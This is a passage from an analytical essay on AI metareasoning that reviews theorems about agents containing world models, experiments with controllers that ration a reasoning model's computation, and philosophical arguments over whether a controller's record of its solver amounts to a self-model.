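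The guarantee is weak for rare events. If an event's true probability is 0.01, the error limit at depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.1 is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent could therefore meet the standard without having learned that the event ever happens. This could matter for a controller, because a solver's breakthroughs on hard problems may well be rare.

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. None of their agents met the theorem's standard, since each failed completely on some goals, but the recovered probabilities were still fairly accurate. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents that had learned from 500 random steps and 0.034 for those that had learned from 10,000. These agents already planned with an explicit model, though the procedure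 had no access to it. The experiment therefore supports the procedure, but it doesn't test whether agents without an explicit model end up with one, and the evidence for that claim is the proof.

The theorem shows that an agent's choices contain enough information for someone to reconstruct the probabilities, which might be useful for inspecting a controller. It doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan, or that the model is a separate part of the agent. This result is weaker than what Nelson and Narens meant by a mental simulation, but much stronger than the good regulator theorem.

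### Agents that look only one step ahead

At depth 1 the bound gives no information, which could mean either that short-sighted agents need no model or that the proof is too weak to reveal the one they have. Richens and colleagues settled this with a second theorem. They proved that if an optimal agent's goals must all come true immediately after its first action, its choices place no limit on any transition probability.

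This is because the agent only needs to know which action is best for each goal. Suppose one action reaches the target with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.8. The agent chooses the first, but it would do the same if the probabilities were 0.02 and 0.01. The proof considers environments in which all actions have the same effect. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the agent's choices can't rule out any value between 0 and 1. We can infer from the choices that one action is at least as good as another for a given goal, but not how good either is.

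The myopic controllers of rational metareasoning may need a model of the solver because, unlike the agents in the theorem, they weigh the expected gain from a step of thinking against a penalty for taking it. If a controller makes the right choice at every penalty, the penalty at which it stops thinking reveals the gain it expects. This is an inference from the formula for the value of computation and goes beyond what Richens and colleagues proved.

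How much such a controller must encode depends on how varied its decisions are. In the earlier example, examining move B had a one-third chance of raising its estimate from 0.40 to 0.70, above move A's 0.50, so the expected gain was about 0.067. With a second solver, the examination might instead raise B's estimate to 0.60 with probability two thirds or lower it to zero, which gives the same average of 0.40 and the same expected gain. A controller that always faced this choice could treat the two solvers alike, whatever the penalty on computation. But if A's estimate were 0.60, examining B would be worth 0.033 with the first solver and nothing with the second. A controller that had to choose well for every penalty and every value of A would have to encode the full distribution of possible results, P(b′ | c, b).

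This is similar to Wentworth's condition. In both cases, the variety of the tasks forces the controller to contain a model, and looking many steps ahead is only one source of variety.

### Random choices and hidden states

The first theorem assumed that the agent never acts at random and always sees the full state of its environment. Few real controllers meet both conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both assumptions.

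For agents that act at random, the failure rate must be below one half. Otherwise, an agent could choose between the two bets by tossing a coin every time and reveal nothing. The guarantee is also looser for these agents. With a probability of 0.4, a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the limit on the error rises from 0.07 to about 0.12.

The extension to hidden states is surprising because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that once the agent has chosen a bet, carrying it out takes very little skill. If the agent acts at random for long enough, it will take the right action in the right state as often as the bet requires. The only real decision is which bet to choose, and choosing well depends on knowing the transition probability. But the goals refer to the true states, so the agent may achieve one without being able to tell. If the goals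 referred only to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the hidden probabilities. For example, a controller that reads a solver's text but not its internal activations would need to know about the activations only if its goals concerned them.

Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough. The agent can choose between bets such as one move to s′ and two misses in a row. If the true probability of moving to s′ is 0.4, an optimal agent prefers one miss (0.60) to one move (0.40), and one move to two misses (0.36). These two choices place the probability between 0.38 and 0.50. For agents that don't act at random and have a failure rate below one half, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, apart from a logarithmic factor, rather than 1/√n.

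### When the environment is the solver

None of these papers discusses a controller whose environment is another reasoning system, so applying their results to one is an inference. It seems natural to treat the solver's states as the environment's states, the controller's orders as the actions, and P(b′ | c, b) as the transition probabilities. A controller that satisfied the papers' assumptions would then have to contain a model of the solver, even if nobody had designed one. But most controllers violate those assumptions in several ways.

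First, the theorem assumes an agent with many goals. Recovering the probability of one transition takes a series of related bets, and each transition needs its own series. A controller that only decides whether to stop or continue has a single goal: to get good answers without wasting computation. Nobody asks it to make the solver fail at most 20 times out of 50, so its ordinary work doesn't guarantee that it could choose well between such bets. Even if it works on thousands of questions, its goal is the same for each one.

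The solver would also need to be able to return to earlier states, because the proof depends on repeating the same action in the same state. But a language model's reasoning trace only grows, and stopping is normally final. A designer could get around this by restarting the solver from a saved state. This works best if the solver's parameters are frozen, because the transition probabilities must not change between repetitions.

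Another option is to define the states more broadly. The Lean system, for instance, returns to the state "two failed attempts" on many different lemmas. But some of these lemmas are much harder than others, so the state has no fixed probability of success. The solver that could repair only half of its questions had the same problem.

The assumption about time may be the hardest to satisfy. In the theorem, an agent can take as long as it likes, and only success counts, but controllers exist because thinking uses resources. If each computation reduced the reward by 0.05, a bet with fifty repetitions would reduce it by at least 2.50. A controller that could win at most 1 would have no reason to take the bet, so we couldn't tell from its refusal whether it knew the odds. Cifuentes warns that his result on hidden states might not hold if a penalty for time were added, and such a penalty is a basic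 part of rational metareasoning.

The results therefore come closest to covering a general-purpose controller that can restart its solver freely, has computation to spare and must carry out a wide range of instructions about what the solver should produce. Maestro's coordinator has some of these features, since it works on many theorems and can respond to a failure in several ways. But the results are only suggestive even for this coordinator, because it always pursues the same kind of goal, a finished proof, and nobody has measured how close it comes to the best possible coordinator.

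It doesn't cover fixed limits on attempts, timers, token-count thresholds or the stop-or-retry rule in the Lean system. The Lean controller still has an explicit model of its solver, and it saved more computation when its information about the prover was better. Nelson and Narens were probably right that a model of the solver helps, at least when it is accurate, but a controller with a narrow enough job can do without one. None of these theorems settles whether a solver model forms inside a controller that learns its rule by trial and error on a single objective. The only way to find out is to examine trained controllers.

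## What trained controllers know about their solvers

A controller can learn its job without anyone measuring the solver first. It tries different orders, receives a reward that depends on the answer and the computation used, and becomes more likely to repeat the choices that led to higher rewards. Researchers call this *model-free* control because the controller doesn't have to estimate the probabilities P(b′ | c, b) separately. The approach is older than today's reasoning models. Svegliato and colleagues (2020) used it to learn when to stop an anytime algorithm. Earlier controllers needed a performance profile compiled in advance to make that decision.

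The name describes how the controller learns, not whether it ends up with a model of its solver. Two systems from September 2026 give some evidence on this. One has a small controller that learned from rewards. The other's controller is a general-purpose language model that was given written instructions but not trained for the role.

### Four orders and a reward

The controller in *MetaCtrl* is a 4-billion-parameter language model that started as an ordinary Qwen3 model. During training it directed a solver whose own parameters stayed fixed, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its much larger R1 model.

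The solver writes the first passage of its reasoning by itself, then pauses at the ends of paragraphs so that the controller can pick one of four actions. *Continue* changes nothing. The other three each add a fixed sentence to the solver's text, meant to prompt a more concise derivation (*fast think*), the shortest remaining route to the answer (*skip think*), or an immediate conclusion (*stop think*). The fast think sentence is "Let's keep only the essential derivation, avoid repetition, and proceed efficiently", which reads like something the solver might have written itself. All three depend on the solver following the added sentence, since even stop think doesn't cut it off.

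The controller has access to the problem and the solver's reasoning, but not to the solver's internal activations or word probabilities. It also can't contribute any mathematics. In one example, the solver had to compute z + 1/z + z² + 1/z² for a complex number z other than 1 whose fifth power is 1. Without a controller, it found the correct answer, −1, and then derived it again in several other ways, using 7,043 tokens. With the controller, it used 957. The controller chose "fast think" once near the beginning and "stop think" just after the solver first reached −1.

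For training, the controller and solver made eight attempts at each of a set of mathematics problems. The reward for an attempt that used L tokens was:

R = 1 + 0.5 × (L_max − L) / (L_max − L_min) if the answer was right

R = −1 if it was wrong

L_max and L_min are the lengths of the longest and shortest correct attempts at the same problem. Suppose three of four attempts are correct, with lengths of 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, and the fourth is wrong. The rewards are 1.5, 1.25, 1 and −1, which average about 0.69. Training makes the controller's choices in the three correct attempts more likely, especially those in the shortest, and its choices in the wrong attempt much less likely.

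The reward also sets how much accuracy the controller should give up for brevity. If the solver has probability p of being right after long reasoning and q after short reasoning, the expected rewards are about 2p − 1 and 2.5q − 1. These are equal when q is 0.8p, so shortening the reasoning raises the expected reward as long as it lowers the chance of success by less than a fifth. Doubling the bonus for brevity raises this limit to a third. In an experiment with the doubled bonus, the controller saved more tokens on every benchmark, but accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, fell from 88.0% to 82.0%.

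### How well the four orders work

The main comparison used four benchmarks: MATH-500, the 2024 AIME (an American school competition), the olympiad-level Omni-MATH, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The same controller then directed four other solvers without further training. For the Qwen3 and Llama solvers, OlympiadBench replaced Omni-MATH.

| Solver | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with controller | Tokens saved |
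| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (used in training) | 53.3% | 59.0% | 47.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 62.3% | 62.1% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0% | 70.5% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.0% | 74.1% | 53.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 50.3% | 54.1% | 53.9% |

(The Llama row averages four separately published results. The paper's abstract gives slightly different averages for some solvers, apparently from a wider set of benchmarks.)

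The token savings look reliable, ranging from 28.6% to 72.1% across all the solvers and benchmarks, including a set of programming problems. They also saved more time than the controller took to run. When a Qwen3 solver and the controller shared one graphics processor, answers took 57.3% less time on average.

The gains in accuracy are harder to interpret. On the training solver, the AIME score rose from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more problems out of thirty. Eight variants of the controller, with different rewards or design choices, all scored between 22.7% and 44.0% on the AIME, below the solver working alone. Luck could therefore account for much of the gain.

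The largest gain in accuracy was on GPQA Diamond, from 32.8% to 42.4%, but another controller, ACTS, reached 40.9% without shortening the reasoning. The baseline figures come from earlier papers whose settings the experimenters copied, so small differences in set-up may explain part of the improvement. A cautious reading is that the controller roughly halves the length of the solver's reasoning without reducing its accuracy.

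### One solver or a type of solver

These savings required knowledge that a good general-purpose model doesn't already have. The experimenters tried five recent general-purpose models as the controller, including one with 552 billion parameters. With each of them, the 7B solver scored lower on MATH-500 (71.4% to 84.6%) than it did with no controller (85.2%). Several of these models often told the solver to take shortcuts on difficult problems. The five presumably had at least as much mathematical knowledge as the 4B controller, but they lacked experience of how this solver's answers change when it is told to hurry.

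The 4B model had the same fault before training. At the hardest level of MATH-500, it chose "fast think" 86.9% of the time and "continue" only 0.6%. After training, it chose "continue" 77.2% of the time at the hardest level and 65.8% at the easiest. It was also three times as likely to choose "stop think" at the easiest level as at the hardest. Training mostly taught the controller to leave the solver alone, more often on hard problems than on easy ones.

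The controller seems to have learned something general about reasoning text, such as what a finished argument looks like and how often rechecking one changes the answer. It kept saving tokens with all four unfamiliar solvers. A controller that relied on facts about one solver, for instance that a certain 7B model usually needs about 3,000 tokens for an olympiad problem, should do badly with a solver that needs a different amount.

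The controller also intervened at different rates for different solvers. On the AIME, it intervened at 18.1% of pauses with Qwen3-8B and 13.2% with the larger Qwen3-14B. On GPQA Diamond, it intervened more often with the larger solver, at 38.1% of pauses compared with 34.2% for the smaller one. Nobody told the controller which solver it was directing, so these differences must come from the text the solvers wrote. The controller seems to have a model of a type of solver, which it adjusts to the individual by reading its work.

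It is unclear how broad that type is. Three of the five solvers learned to reason from R1's output, and the controller comes from the same family as the other two. All of them reason at length and recheck their answers. A solver that stated its answer first, or rarely repeated itself, would be a harder test.

The transfer results also don't show how much solver-specific knowledge would add. Measuring that would require training a second controller on the 32B solver and comparing it with the transferred one. Accuracy on the 32B solver might be unchanged because the controller is still fitted to the mistakes of a 7B model, or equally because this solver gets fewer answers wrong through excessive reasoning. Qwen3-14B did improve, though it was at least as unfamiliar to the controller.

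These results all concern the controller's behaviour, so they don't show what it represents internally. The theorem of Richens and colleagues can't show this either, because this controller has only one goal. A researcher could train a simple classifier on the controller's internal activations to test whether they encode the solver's chance of success. If they did, the controller would have more information about its solver than its orders show.

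Variants of the controller show some limits on its knowledge. A controller built from a 1.7B model matched the original controller's accuracy on MATH-500 but saved only 19.7% of the tokens instead of 42.5%, so recognising when reasoning has become unnecessary seems to take some ability. Adding a fifth action, *check*, reduced both accuracy and savings on all five benchmarks tested. When the controller intervened every 300 tokens instead of at the ends of paragraphs, the solver's reasoning was longer than with no controller, perhaps because many of the pauses came mid-thought.

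### A controller that writes its own assessment

The second system directs much longer pieces of work. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's Meta-Reasoning Agent, in which a controller assigns tasks to workers and decides which of their results to build on. The workers together are the solver. On reasoning problems, each worker is a single call to a language model. On programming tasks, each worker is a coding agent that can edit files and run tests. The controller and the workers use the same language model, in separate calls.

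The controller works in cycles of four stages. In *Assess*, it reads the workers' latest results and rewrites a short account of what the run has established. In *Propose*, it lists possible next steps, such as repairing a proof, checking one lemma or starting again. It isn't told the remaining budget at this stage, so that it won't leave out a good option too early because that option would use a lot of the budget. In *Evaluate*, it weighs the options against the budget. In *Dispatch*, it either writes the workers' instructions and selects which earlier results they will see, or submits an existing result as the final answer.

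The third stage has the same purpose as the formula for the value of computation. The controller is prompted to consider each option's expected gain and cost, then rate its value as high, medium or low. It does not calculate these values, and it has no probabilities for an option's possible results. Dahal and colleagues describe the valuation as a prompted, qualitative judgement. One could test these ratings by checking whether the options rated high improved the answer more than those rated low.

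Dahal and colleagues compared this with direct control, in which the controller has the same workers but makes each decision in a single call, with the whole history of the run in view. The budget was 1,200 model calls per task on ProgramBench and 100 on the other benchmarks. ProgramBench asks the system to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The score is the share of hidden tests on which the new program behaves like the original. The other benchmarks cover olympiad proofs, visual puzzles and long chains of reasoning. Each cell gives the score under direct control, then under the Meta-Reasoning Agent:

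| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMO ProofBench-Advanced | 82.7 → 91.3 | 93.3 → 94.6 | 78.0 → 80.2 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 77.5 → 84.2 | 75.8 → 79.2 | 77.5 → 80.0 |
| LongCoT-mini | 53.5 → 62.7 | 64.7 → 65.1 | 65.3 → 66.5 |
| ProgramBench | 46.9 → 48.7 | 63.7 → 71.5 | 65.3 → 67.2 |

All twelve scores rose. Average gains on the three reasoning benchmarks ranged from 3.6 to 4.2 points. On ProgramBench with GPT-5.5, the Meta-Reasoning Agent scored 71.5%, compared with 58.0% for Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. But five of the twelve gains were below two points, and the proof benchmark has only 30 problems, so some of the differences may be noise.

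On ProgramBench with GPT-5.5, direct control stopped after using about 18% of its allowed calls, while the Meta-Reasoning Agent used nearly all of them. The Meta-Reasoning Agent made around five times as many calls and scored 7.8 points higher. Longer runs can't fully explain the higher score. With Opus 4.8, direct control roughly doubled the calls it used as its allowance tripled, but its score rose only from 62.7% to 65.3%.

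The four stages can hurt performance when the budget is small, since each cycle uses at least four calls before any worker starts. At 400 calls on ProgramBench, the Meta-Reasoning Agent scored 56.6% with Opus 4.8, six points below direct control, and was slightly behind direct control with GPT-5.5. In these runs, the controller's thinking didn't help enough to make up for the calls it used.

Because the two systems differ in several ways, the experiment can't show which difference matters. Direct control has no separate stages, no short written account and no tool for looking up earlier results, and Dahal and colleagues note that they didn't test these parts separately. The short account alone may explain much of the difference in results, since the history that direct control reads exceeded a million characters in its longest runs, and models have trouble finding relevant information in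 texts that long.

### Judging the work instead of the worker

The Meta-Reasoning Agent's written account is easy to inspect and contains little about the workers. On ProgramBench, it lists which features of the program work, which are broken, which nobody has verified or attempted, and which approaches have failed. These entries help the controller predict what a worker might achieve next, but they contain almost no information about how reliable the workers are.

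Most of the controller's information about its workers comes from its designers. The prompts for the reasoning benchmarks include a handwritten, one-sentence solver model, which warns that workers tend to report high confidence in answers with subtle errors, so stopping early is risky. The controller may also have expectations from its general training about what is difficult for language models, but the experiments don't measure them.

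The warning was justified for at least one model. Each worker ended its answer by rating its confidence as high, medium or low, and the controller then gave its own verdict on the answer. When Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers on the proof benchmark were ranked by the worker's confidence, a correct proof had a 0.55 chance of ranking above an incorrect one, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The chance was 0.88 when they were ranked by the controller's verdict. The gap was smaller for the other two models and almost disappeared for GPT-5.5 on LongCoT-mini.

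The verdicts show that a controller can get much of the information it needs from the solver's completed output. This controller had the finished proof to examine, could compare it with other attempts, and had instructions to look for errors, so it didn't need to understand the workers better than they understood themselves.

That may also be why general-purpose models did reasonably well here and badly with the four orders. The controller in *MetaCtrl* has to predict whether unfinished reasoning will still lead to the right answer if the solver hurries, and it can't undo a bad order. Meta's controller can request a piece of work, look at the result and ignore it. A controller that can check results afterwards has less to predict beforehand, so it can manage with a weaker model of the solver, but this takes more computation.

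Checking doesn't entirely remove the need for prediction. On the chess problems in LongCoT-mini, the Meta-Reasoning Agent did worse than direct control. In a sample of these runs, Dahal and colleagues found signs that further checking had unsettled correct answers. The chance that another round spoils a correct answer is one of the two numbers in the earlier example. A controller that knew this chance was high for chess could have stopped sooner, but its prompts gave no indication of this.

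### Solvers that ration their own thinking

If solvers could divide their computation well on their own, a separate controller would add little. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they can by giving a reasoning model exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with the points for each question and a single token budget for the whole exam. The model could answer in any order and skip questions.

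The seven models mostly started at the top of the page and worked down. As the exams grew longer, they gave less attention to the questions near the end. The five open-weight models did substantial work on 80% of the questions in the short exams but only 40% in the long ones. Point values made little difference. When the hardest questions came first and carried the fewest points, the two strongest models still worked roughly in the printed order and scored 16 to 19 points lower than when the easy, valuable questions came first.

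The models also persisted with questions that were probably beyond them. Fan and colleagues had each model answer every question separately with up to 40,960 tokens. In one set of ten-question exams, the models used an average of 32% of their tokens on questions they had each got wrong in that separate test. They chose the questions that offered them the most points per token no more often than random selection would have.

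Asking the models to plan their budget beforehand made them spread their effort over more questions, but didn't make them favour the more valuable ones. This could be because they can't tell which questions suit them, or because they can tell but don't act on it, and the exams don't show which.

An equal split, which gives each question its own prompt and the same share of the budget, is a useful comparison because it requires no knowledge of the solver. With five questions, the models did 2.6 points better on average when they divided the budget themselves. With twenty, every model did worse than under the equal split, by 5.0 points on average. Part of this difference may come from the separate prompts, which also keep questions from interfering with one another. Still, a controller with no model of the solver could probably have divided the budget better than these models did in the twenty-question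 exams.

Training can make a solver considerably better at this. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with 1.5 billion parameters to estimate how many tokens each problem would need before solving it. The model chooses between fewer than 256, 256 to 512, and more than 512, or skips the problem. It first learned from its own sampled solutions, which the experimenters labelled with their actual lengths. Problems that it repeatedly failed to solve became examples of when to skip. It then practised on sets of three problems with a shared limit of 1,024 tokens, earning a point only when both the answer and the length estimate were correct.

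After training, the labels matched the actual lengths 87% to 92% of the time. This is a kind of self-knowledge, but the figure probably overstates how well the model can predict its own behaviour. The model is also rewarded for making its predictions come true, for example by keeping a solution short after labelling it as short. A separate controller that only predicts the length of the solver's solutions can't improve its accuracy in this way.

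On papers with the hard problems first, training raised the average score from 0.15 to 0.93 out of 3 (5% to 31% of the maximum) when the budget was 512 tokens. It also raised the score from 21% to 38% when the budget was 4,096 tokens, which no longer seemed to limit the original model. Much of the gain at 512 tokens therefore seems to come from solving the problems better rather than rationing tokens better.

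Zhao and colleagues also tested a version closer to the two-module design, in which a separate general-purpose planner estimated how much computation each problem would need and advised the untrained solver which to skip. On the hard 512-token papers, this raised the score only from 0.15 to 0.16, and with the larger budget the score fell, though the planner was more useful on multiple-choice and programming questions. The planner had no experience of the solver and saw only the problems. The controller in *MetaCtrl* also had no experience of its new solvers, but it could read their reasoning as it developed. A controller apparently needs experience of its solver, access to the solver's reasoning, or both.

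The most informative comparison for the self-model question is with a solver trained similarly but without cost labels, so that only correct answers counted. At the training budget, it scored slightly higher on the hard papers than the solver with labels, 1.19 against 1.12. At 512 tokens, a budget neither had trained with, its score fell to 0.68, while the solver with labels scored 0.93. The solver could learn good habits without predicting its own behaviour when conditions stayed the same. The explicit predictions became useful when the budget changed, which is when a designer would most want to rely on them.

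## When a model of the solver counts as a self-model

A controller can hold its knowledge of the solver in trained parameters, in a couple of measured numbers or in a running written account. According to the relocation claim, this knowledge is the system's self-model, which has moved out of the solver. Whether that is right depends on what counts as a self-model, and the definition used so far has three requirements.

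To count as a self-model, a representation must describe the system that has it (*subject*) and guide the same thing it describes (*use*), and the system must take it to be about itself (*recognition*). In people these conditions nearly always occur together, so one word is enough for all three. In a solver with a separate controller, some of these conditions can easily hold without the others, and this occasionally happens in a person too.

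### The shopper with the torn sack

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the philosopher John Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with every lap. Perry finally realised that he was the shopper he was chasing, and stopped to rearrange the sack in his cart.

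He had correctly believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. One could object that this belief wasn't really about him, only about whoever had the sack. So Perry adds mirrors at the ends of the counter. Now he sees his own reflection, takes it for another shopper, points and says truly that *he* is making a mess. This belief is about Perry and guides his movements, but it makes him speed up instead of stopping, only because he doesn't recognize that he is the shopper in the mirror.

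More information of the same sort wouldn't help. If Perry had learned that John Perry was making a mess, he would have had a reason to check his cart only if he also believed that he was John Perry. On this account, the believer's state explains the change in behaviour. Everyone ready to say "I am making a mess" looks in their own cart, although each believes it of a different person. Perry calls beliefs about who one is, where one is and what time it is "locating beliefs". For example, a professor who knows that a meeting starts at noon may sit in his office until he realises that it is noon *now*.

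Not all philosophers accept that words like "I" and "now" are indispensable in this way. The *Belgrade Philosophical Annual* devoted an issue to the question in 2022, in which Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, maintained that some indexicals are essential in his original sense. For controllers, it is enough to accept the more modest claim that two systems can have the same description of a solver and need to act differently because the description fits only one of them.

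### Four kinds of content

A record about a solver can contain at least four kinds of information:

- *Success rates*, for example that the solver repairs a wrong answer with probability 0.40.
- *The state of the current run*, for example that the prover has failed twice on this lemma.
- *Construction and training*, for example that the solver has 7 billion parameters and learned to reason from the output of a larger model.
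- *Self-location*, for example "I am the system being tested now".

An engineer could write down the success rates, the state of the run and the training history in the third person without losing anything, but a third-person account of self-location leaves something out. If the engineer writes that a certain system is being tested now, that system can read and believe this without knowing that it is the system being tested.

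This gap remains even if the third-person information is complete. In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979), David Lewis imagines two gods who know every true proposition about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each knows that both gods exist and what each of them does, but neither knows which of the two he is. If one of them found out, he would know more than before, yet there was no true proposition left for him to learn. Lewis concludes that knowledge of this kind consists in ascribing a property to oneself, here the property of living on the tallest mountain. (By a proposition he means a set of possible worlds, and his argument is aimed at that conception.)

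Lewis also discusses an easier case from Perry. Rudolf Lingens, who has amnesia, is lost in the Stanford library, where he reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library. He can't work out from the books alone who or where he is, but he can also look around. If his reading convinces him that exactly one person is facing the shelves he sees, and that this person is Rudolf Lingens, he can work out who and where he is.

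So third-person knowledge doesn't include self-location, but it can supply most of what is needed to work it out. A language model would be in a position like Lingens's if it knew how its developers run their tests and received a prompt matching that description. A controller that has only a repair rate and a count of rounds would not be, because those numbers fit many solvers and nothing else in its input could narrow them down.

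### An architecture with a "model of self"

At least one family of systems, SOFAI (Slow and Fast AI), has a component with this name. Researchers at IBM and several universities designed SOFAI. A fast solver proposes an answer from past experience and attaches a confidence level. A metacognitive module, the controller here, then either accepts the answer or activates a slower solver that reasons about the problem.

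*Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2021) describes a controller that consults a "model of self". This model records the solvers' past decisions, the rewards these earned, the time and memory each solver used, and the resources still available. It also records how much the controller itself has consumed. Two other stores hold a model of the world, covering tasks and the environment, and a model of other agents.

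Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation*, built a version that finds its way across a grid of 81 cells, some of which carry penalties. Its model of self is a collection of past routes with their moves, rewards, lengths and times. At each cell, the controller checks whether it has enough experience of that cell, whether the present route is going worse than usual and whether the fast solver is confident. If any of these checks fails and there is enough experience of the slow solver, it calculates

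(expected reward of the slow solver − expected reward of the fast solver's move) / (slow solver's expected time / time remaining)

and activates the slow solver if there is time for it and the result is above a set threshold. Suppose the slow solver usually takes 2 of the remaining 10 seconds and the expected rewards are −30 and −50. The gain of 20 divided by 0.2 gives 100. This is a rough relative of the value of computation, except that it divides by the cost instead of subtracting it.

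The record in the grid version therefore holds success rates and the state of the current run, but no self-location. Its name is not good evidence that it is a self-model either. *Fast and Slow Planning* (Fabiano, Horesh and colleagues, 2023), which adapts SOFAI to planning problems, assigns past experience to the model of self in one section and to the model of the world in another, and the program would run identically under either label.

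The wavering may arise because the same record serves as a model of the world for the fast solver and as a model of the solvers for the controller. In the grid version, the fast solver uses past routes to decide where to move next, so it uses each entry mainly as information about the grid, such as which move turned out well from a given cell. The controller takes counts and averages from the same entries to judge how well each solver does.

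SOFAI's separate store for other agents is more interesting than the name "model of self". A system with both stores would presumably treat a record differently depending on which store held it, which would be a rudimentary form of recognition. But the grid version has no model of others, so its model of self has nothing to contrast with.

### The case that the self-model has only moved

The best argument for the relocation claim treats the solver and the controller as one system. That system represents part of itself and uses the representation to decide whether to keep thinking. The solver has no access to the representation, but the argument doesn't require it to. Similarly, a person who takes the lift because she knows her knee gives way on stairs is using self-knowledge, even though that knowledge isn't stored in her knee.

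The case for treating the two modules as one system can draw on *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), which gives the best-known argument for drawing such boundaries widely. In their example, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook he always carries. To visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it, because the entry guides his actions in the same way that her memory guides hers.

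Clark and Chalmers mention four features that make the notebook part of Otto's mind. He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can get at the information easily, he accepts it automatically, and he consciously endorsed it in the past. A controller with a measured repair rate meets the first three at least as well as Otto does, since it reads that rate before every round and has no way to reject it. It fails the fourth because an engineer supplied the rate, but Clark and Chalmers aren't sure the fourth is necessary. They also see no reason in principle why another thinker couldn't play the notebook's role.

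Some current usage is consistent with their view. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as the model plus its harness, the surrounding code that builds prompts, calls tools and tracks the state of the work. Under this definition, a controller in the harness would be part of the agent.

The notebook argument doesn't carry over directly to controllers, because Otto reads his own notebook, while the controller, not the solver, reads the repair rate. The analogy therefore makes the record part of the controller's mind (if it has one), and including the solver requires a further argument. Clark and Chalmers argue that two things form a single cognitive system when they interact in both directions and removing one lowers performance. Monitoring and control are a two-way interaction, and the Lean prover needed more computation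 without the part that predicted its success. So the relocation claim relies more on this coupling argument than on the notebook.

The other, more serious gap is that an entry in Otto's notebook can be part of his mind without being self-knowledge, as the museum's address is. If the notebook also said "Otto must take his tablets at noon", that sentence would be about Otto, but he would take the tablets only if he knew that he was Otto and that it was noon. Counting the notebook as part of his mind doesn't give him that knowledge.

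### The case that there is no self-model

A critic of the relocation claim can point out that the solver never reads the record, that the controller is describing another module, and that the record contains no first-person reference.

The knee example makes the solver's ignorance a much weaker argument. That ignorance shows that the *solver* has no self-model, which is also part of the relocation claim. The solver also isn't ignorant in every design; SOFAI's fast solver is an exception.

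The objection that the controller describes another module is stronger, and Brie Gertler's draft *The Narrow Mind* gives reasons to take it seriously. She imagines a woman, Elsa, whose beliefs an evil demon produces at will. The demon is always present, Elsa accepts the beliefs automatically, and she once gave him general permission to choose them. Her relation to the demon therefore has all the features of Otto's relation to his notebook. Yet if Elsa wonders whether something outside her is controlling her thoughts, she is wondering about the demon. The controller in *MetaCtrl* is uncomfortably similar, since it adds sentences to the solver's reasoning that the solver might have written itself. Constant influence on a system's thinking doesn't seem enough to make something part of that system.

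Gertler also imagines that Otto shares the notebook with his twin. The same entry would then be a belief of both, so their minds would overlap, which she finds deeply troubling. Such overlap would be routine for software. One controller can direct a thousand copies of a solver, and on the wide view the same repair rate would belong to a thousand self-models. I don't think this is absurd, since the copies do have the same repair rate, but it makes the record look more like a manufacturer's data sheet than self-knowledge.

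She herself proposes that only currently active states, such as a thought someone is having now, strictly belong to the mind. This would exclude a stored repair rate, but also everything a person knows about herself and isn't thinking about at the moment, so it is too strict to distinguish a self-model that has moved from one that has disappeared.

Without an agreed boundary for the self, it is unclear what a record of the solver's performance describes. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) considers what "I" might refer to when a language model uses it. One candidate is the underlying model, meaning the architecture and the trained weights. Another is that model plus the saved state of one conversation. On the first view, average success rates describe the self, and a list of what failed this afternoon covers only an episode in its history. On the second, the list describes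 the self directly, while the averages describe a population of selves that includes it.

Clark and Chalmers require the coupling to be reliable. By that standard, there is a good case that a controller is in the same system as its solver if it was fitted to that solver and always runs with it, but not if it directs a different solver every week. Many designs will fall in between, and there may be no fact that settles whether they are one system or two.

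Moving the boundary doesn't affect the remaining objection, that the record contains no "I". It changes which things are parts of the system, but not what the record contains or how the controller uses it.

### Two numbers

The controller in the earlier example of repeated review has only two numbers, which measure how often its solver keeps a right answer and how often it repairs a wrong one. These numbers describe the solver and determine when it stops, so they guide what they describe wherever one draws the system's boundary. Whether they also describe the system that uses them depends on that boundary. They describe part of the system if it includes the solver, but something outside it if the system is the controller alone. This part of the dispute is about where the system ends, and people who disagree about it can still agree on everything the program does.

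With either boundary, the system doesn't seem to recognize the model as a model of itself. If someone replaced the numbers with those of a different solver, the controller would use them in the same way. That alone proves little, since people also act on false information about themselves. But a person who learned that the numbers described someone else could stop relying on them, whereas this controller has no way to represent whose numbers they are.

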